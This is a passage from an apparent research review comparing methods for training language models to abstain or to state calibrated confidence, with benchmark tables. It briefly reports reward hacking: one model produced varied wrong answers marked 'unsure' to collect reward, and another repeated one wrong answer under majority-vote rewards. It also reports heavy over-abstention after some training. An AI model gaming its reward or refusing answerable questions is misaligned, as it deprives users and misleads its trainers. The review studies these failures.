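| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 4.5 / 25.2 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

Reinforcement learning removed many wrong answers on all three new datasets and kept most of the right ones, while R-Tuning lost many right answers. Both methods used correctness labels, so the label source does not explain the difference. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model abstained 91% of the time after R-Tuning and 2.7% of the time after reinforcement learning, which also led it to solve slightly more problems than before.

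The transfer was still incomplete. On MuSiQue, both models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, with and without retrieved documents, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. For Qwen2.5 7B without retrieval, R-Tuning scored slightly better than reinforcement learning on NQ and MuSiQue because it abstained on most questions.

Gao and colleagues tried to preserve more of the model's right answers. Their method, also called KARL, sets the reward according to the group of responses sampled for a question. If at least one response is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. To keep the model from learning to abstain every time, the first stage of training uses half of the questions to reward only right answers.

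The group-based reward lowers the break-even point. Consider one reply in a group of eight, and suppose the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering earns +1 with probability p. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, or above about 20%. (This leaves out GRPO's comparison with the group average.) The method should produce models that answer more and make more errors than the ordinary three-way reward does, and it did for Llama 3.1 8B:

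| Test set | Three-way reward: right / wrong | Selective risk | KARL: right / wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (training dataset) | 34.9 / 11.5 | 25% | 42.7 / 16.7 | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 61.4 / 6.3 | 9% | 67.9 / 8.6 | 11% |
| BioASQ | 39.0 / 4.0 | 9% | 57.7 / 9.5 | 14% |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.9 / 10.0 | 12% | 80.0 / 10.9 | 12% |

On BioASQ, KARL gave 18.7 more right answers per hundred questions and 5.5 more wrong ones, a lead of about 13 points if right and wrong answers count equally. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, that lead shrinks to about two points, the methods are nearly tied on TriviaQA, and KARL is worse on NQ. The paper says KARL had the highest reliability score on every dataset for both models, but its table shows the three-way reward scoring higher for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, with 91.1 to KARL's 89.4.

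A single trained model would be more useful if it could adapt to different penalties for wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do this. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess had no penalty.

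They had more success asking the model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. With correctness counted as 1 or 0, the reward was

correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives -0.27. A simple rule outside the model can then withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's threshold.

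Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and tested on SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions. Training raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.561 to 0.704 on SimpleQA, and from 0.715 to 0.902 on very hard mathematics problems. Average calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which Wu and colleagues describe as comparable to that of much larger models. But the model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, and its confidence was still far too high. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 54% of the time, whereas always abstaining would have been correct 94% of the time. As in the earlier studies of correctness labels, the ranking of answers by confidence carried over better than the confidence levels.

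### Rewards from the model's own agreement

A reward can also depend on how well the model's samples agree. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers to each question, group them by meaning, and have the model mark each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. An answer earns the reward if the model marks it "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if the model marks it "unsure" and its group is smaller.

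Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Semantic entropy gives the question one score, so a method that labels questions by entropy treats all ten answers alike. The new reward, FISCORE, teaches the model to keep the six answers that agree and withhold the other four.

An and Xu trained on ParaRel and tested on three new datasets. They also fine-tuned models in the ordinary way on correctness labels and on two kinds of self-assessed uncertainty, so their experiment is another direct comparison of label sources. The scores use the same reliability measure that An and colleagues used to test GeoDe. This measure combines right answers on questions the original model knew with abstentions on those it did not.

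| Model | Training | ParaRel (training dataset) | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning, correctness labels | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| | Fine-tuning, string entropy | 75.2 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| | Fine-tuning, semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning, semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| | FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
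| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning, correctness labels | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| | Fine-tuning, string entropy | 70.1 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| | Fine-tuning, semantic entropy | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning, semantic entropy | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| | FISCORE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Of the three fine-tuning methods, correctness labels did best on ParaRel for both models but did not reliably keep that lead on the new datasets. Their average score there was 44.2 for Llama, between string entropy (47.2) and semantic entropy (39.6). For Qwen, all three averages were within two points of each other. The lost lead fits the dataset-cue argument. However, correctness labels beat semantic entropy in four of the six shifted tests, which fits poorly with the consistent advantage that Tjandra and colleagues reported for semantic entropy.

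The training method mattered more than the label. With the same semantic entropy data, reinforcement learning scored 7 to 27 points higher than fine-tuning on the new datasets. Switching between correctness and semantic entropy labels changed scores on those datasets by at most 9 points. Fine-tuning scored lower partly because all three fine-tuned models abstained far too often. Llama answered 68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before fine-tuning and only 20% to 26% after.

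FISCORE's total reward includes a bonus for matching the reference answer, so its lead is not evidence for self-assessment alone. When An and Xu removed the bonus, Qwen abstained on almost every TriviaQA question. It could earn the remaining reward by producing varied wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". Their main comparison also lacks an otherwise identical model trained with a reward based only on correctness, so it can't show which source of reward transfers better.

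The accuracy bonus doesn't correct confident errors either. If nine of ten samples give the same wrong answer, the model gets the confidence reward for marking it "sure" and nothing for marking it "unsure". The accuracy bonus is zero in both cases, so the reference answers encourage the model to find a better answer but don't teach it to mark a wrong one "unsure".

### Whether training improves on prompting or answer selection

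Telling a model the penalty for errors, without changing its weights, takes less compute than training it. *I-CALM* (2026) states rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt, along with instructions that encourage humility and truthfulness. If a prompt can produce the same behaviour, training adds less.

But a prompt can make a model abstain without making it follow the stated scoring rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the rule in the prompt, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above t. At t = 0.75, adding one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less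 than one percentage point. Without it, raising t made the models abstain slightly less often.

Moon then tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold. Training used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, with targets from P(True) adjusted using labelled questions. At an unseen threshold of 0.3, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75, it did no better than the best prompt or always abstaining. The learned behaviour also depended on wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

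Training at four thresholds instead of two partly fixed this. The model now answered less as the threshold rose, but it still did not beat always abstaining at 0.75. In a single run, Qwen2.5 7B did better, scoring below always abstaining at 0.75 before training and above it afterward. Moon's results therefore show that the gain from training may depend heavily on the model, not that training is useless.

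On OLMo 3, a threshold applied outside the model worked better at 0.75. It used the adjusted P(True) to decide whether to release the original model's answer. It needed few labels, beating constant abstention with 200 labelled questions but not with 100. Without adjustment, P(True) did much worse than constant abstention. The adjustment did not always transfer. Across the 12 model versions, a threshold adjusted on TriviaQA let through so many wrong answers on PopQA that, at 0.75, it scored below both the "I abstain" prompt and constant abstention.

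Terven and colleagues reached a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They used reinforcement learning to train four variants three times each, and found no consistent benefit from any of the changes they tested. The best variant averaged 0.009 points per TriviaQA question, compared with 0.024 for a calibrated threshold on P(True) and 0.042 for the separate selector trained on correctness labels. On NQ, all four variants scored lower than always abstaining. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours, while the three selector runs took less than two.

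The selector's ranking also transferred well. Its AUROC was 0.852 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.779 for P(True), and 0.787 on NQ, compared with 0.648. The lead from training on correctness labels therefore grew from 7 points to 14 on NQ, the new dataset. This differs from the weak transfer of correctness probes, but P(True) is an untrained score, and the selector uses adapters throughout the model, which can learn far more than a linear probe. The threshold again transferred poorly to NQ, where only 66% of released answers were right instead of the required 85% or more.

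These were small training runs, and *TruthRL* shows that reinforcement learning can do better with other data and settings. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also disputes the idea that models can't learn to follow a stated threshold. It reports that a model trained with its method, RLEC, learns to adapt its decision to the target in the prompt, without an outside rule to turn confidence into abstention.

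### Labelling the new questions themselves

Researchers can compute a model's uncertainty scores without the annotators or reference answers that correctness labels require. They can therefore score the model's uncertainty on questions from a new subject and train it on those same questions, which largely removes the shift between training and test questions.

In the inequality discussed earlier, this reduces the tracking error, which measures how badly a predictor reproduces the model's uncertainty on new questions. It does not reduce the mismatch between that uncertainty and the model's actual errors, so confident errors on the new subject remain.

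The short-answer results of Tjandra and colleagues suggest how large the advantage could be. Semantic entropy's average AED on familiar datasets was 0.080 better than that of correctness labels on new datasets, more than twice its lead when both were tested on new datasets. This is only a rough estimate, because the averages cover different mixes of test sets and the entropy thresholds depended on labels.

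*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduces SECL, a method that trains a model on new questions as they arrive to correct the confidence it states alongside its answers. When the entropy of the model's output suggests that the kind of question has changed, SECL starts training on 50 questions. For each question, a frozen copy of the model computes P(True) for the model's answer and for several alternatives. SECL compares these values because models tend to agree with whatever answer they are shown.

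If the stated confidence and the P(True) score differ clearly, a small update moves the stated confidence towards the score. For example, if the stated confidence is 0.85 and the score is 0.35, the method caps the difference of 0.50 at 0.15 and halves the result, so the new training target is 0.775.

The researchers gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 questions, moving from school mathematics to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Calibration error fell by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 0.170 to 0.050, below the 0.065 of the P(True) score used for training. The models trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions.

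Part of the improvement may come from lowering confidence across the board. The score that the model learns from is

exp(P(answer)/τ) / [exp(P(answer)/τ) + Σ exp(P(alternative)/τ)]

where P is the P(True) value and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. With three alternatives and the temperature of 0.7 used for Llama 3.2 3B, the score cannot exceed 0.58, even if P(True) is 1 for the answer and 0 for each alternative. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a temperature of 3.0, the limit is 0.32. The choice of temperature therefore largely sets how confident the model will be.

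Hedna and colleagues chose these temperatures in preliminary runs. If they judged those runs by calibration, they used correctness labels in setting the temperatures. They also selected the four models because the P(True) score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, a comparison that requires labels. The updates need no labels, but a user would probably want some before trusting the method on a new model.

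SECL also does not train models to abstain. An abstention rule needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, in addition to being calibrated. A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

Uncertainty distillation needs labels to correct a model's own estimates of confidence. In *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), Hager, Mueller and colleagues sample many answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and use the size of each group as a first estimate of confidence. They then use a held-out set of labelled questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, and adjust the estimates to match. Finally, they train the model to state the adjusted confidence in words. The labelled set can be much smaller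 than the training set, but if the model makes confident errors more often on a new subject, an adjustment made on old questions will leave it overconfident.

### When self-training removes doubt

Training a model on its own output can also change how it reasons. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own responses, often written with extra information in the prompt. When the prompt contained more information, the trained model's responses were shorter and expressed less doubt. Earlier work had found that self-distillation improved performance on science questions, tool use and programming, but it reduced performance in the paper's mathematics experiments. The paper's hypothesis is that the result depends on how well the training tasks cover the test tasks. A model can safely express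 less doubt on familiar kinds of problem, but on unfamiliar ones, expressing doubt may lead it to check its work.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect of doubt more directly. The researchers told each model to reason without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 of its solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned it on them. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. All four figures are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test may have had only 30 problems, in which case Qwen2.5-7B lost two correct answers and Qwen3-8B-Base lost four. At best, the result suggests that training on correct solutions can do harm if they omit something useful.

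The concern applies only indirectly to abstention training, because expressing doubt in the middle of a solution is different from deciding not to answer. But label-free fine-tuning trains a model to repeat the answers it was already confident about, and if those answers contain little doubt, the model may express less doubt elsewhere. Most abstention studies train on short factual answers, so they would not reveal this effect.

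### Self-generated labels on other tasks

On some tasks, training a model on its own labels works as well as training it on human ones. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues searched for labels that did not contradict each other and that a pretrained model could easily predict from one another. They then fine-tuned the model on those labels. This matched training on gold labels for judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and whether statements about common misconceptions were true. It also beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful.

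The method works only when the model already clearly understands the concept. It failed when the researchers asked for an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's training set that preference apart from others. A recent model may well be familiar with the concept of an ambiguous question, but not in the same way with the difference between questions it can and cannot answer, because human text contains no examples of what this particular model knows.

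Training on self-generated rewards can also collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answer to a mathematics problem matched the majority answer among its own samples. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did with rewards based on reference answers. With longer training, the model learned to give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which earned the full reward, and its accuracy collapsed.

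The successes and failures differ partly in whether the model can change its own labels during training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues set the labels before fine-tuning, and SECL computes its scores from a frozen copy of the model. With majority voting, and with FISCORE without its accuracy bonus, the model being trained produced the samples that determined its reward, so it could raise that reward by changing how much the samples agreed, without learning anything about the questions. Both models collapsed, with the mathematics model becoming uniformly consistent and the abstention model uniformly unsure.

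For abstention, this favours computing uncertainty once from the original model and keeping those labels fixed. The labels will slowly go out of date as training changes what the model says. KARL addresses this by sampling again at each step, which it can do safely because it checks the samples against reference answers. Fixed labels also do not correct confident errors. A few hundred labelled questions from the new subject would be too few to train on, but they could be used to estimate how common those errors are and to set the threshold.
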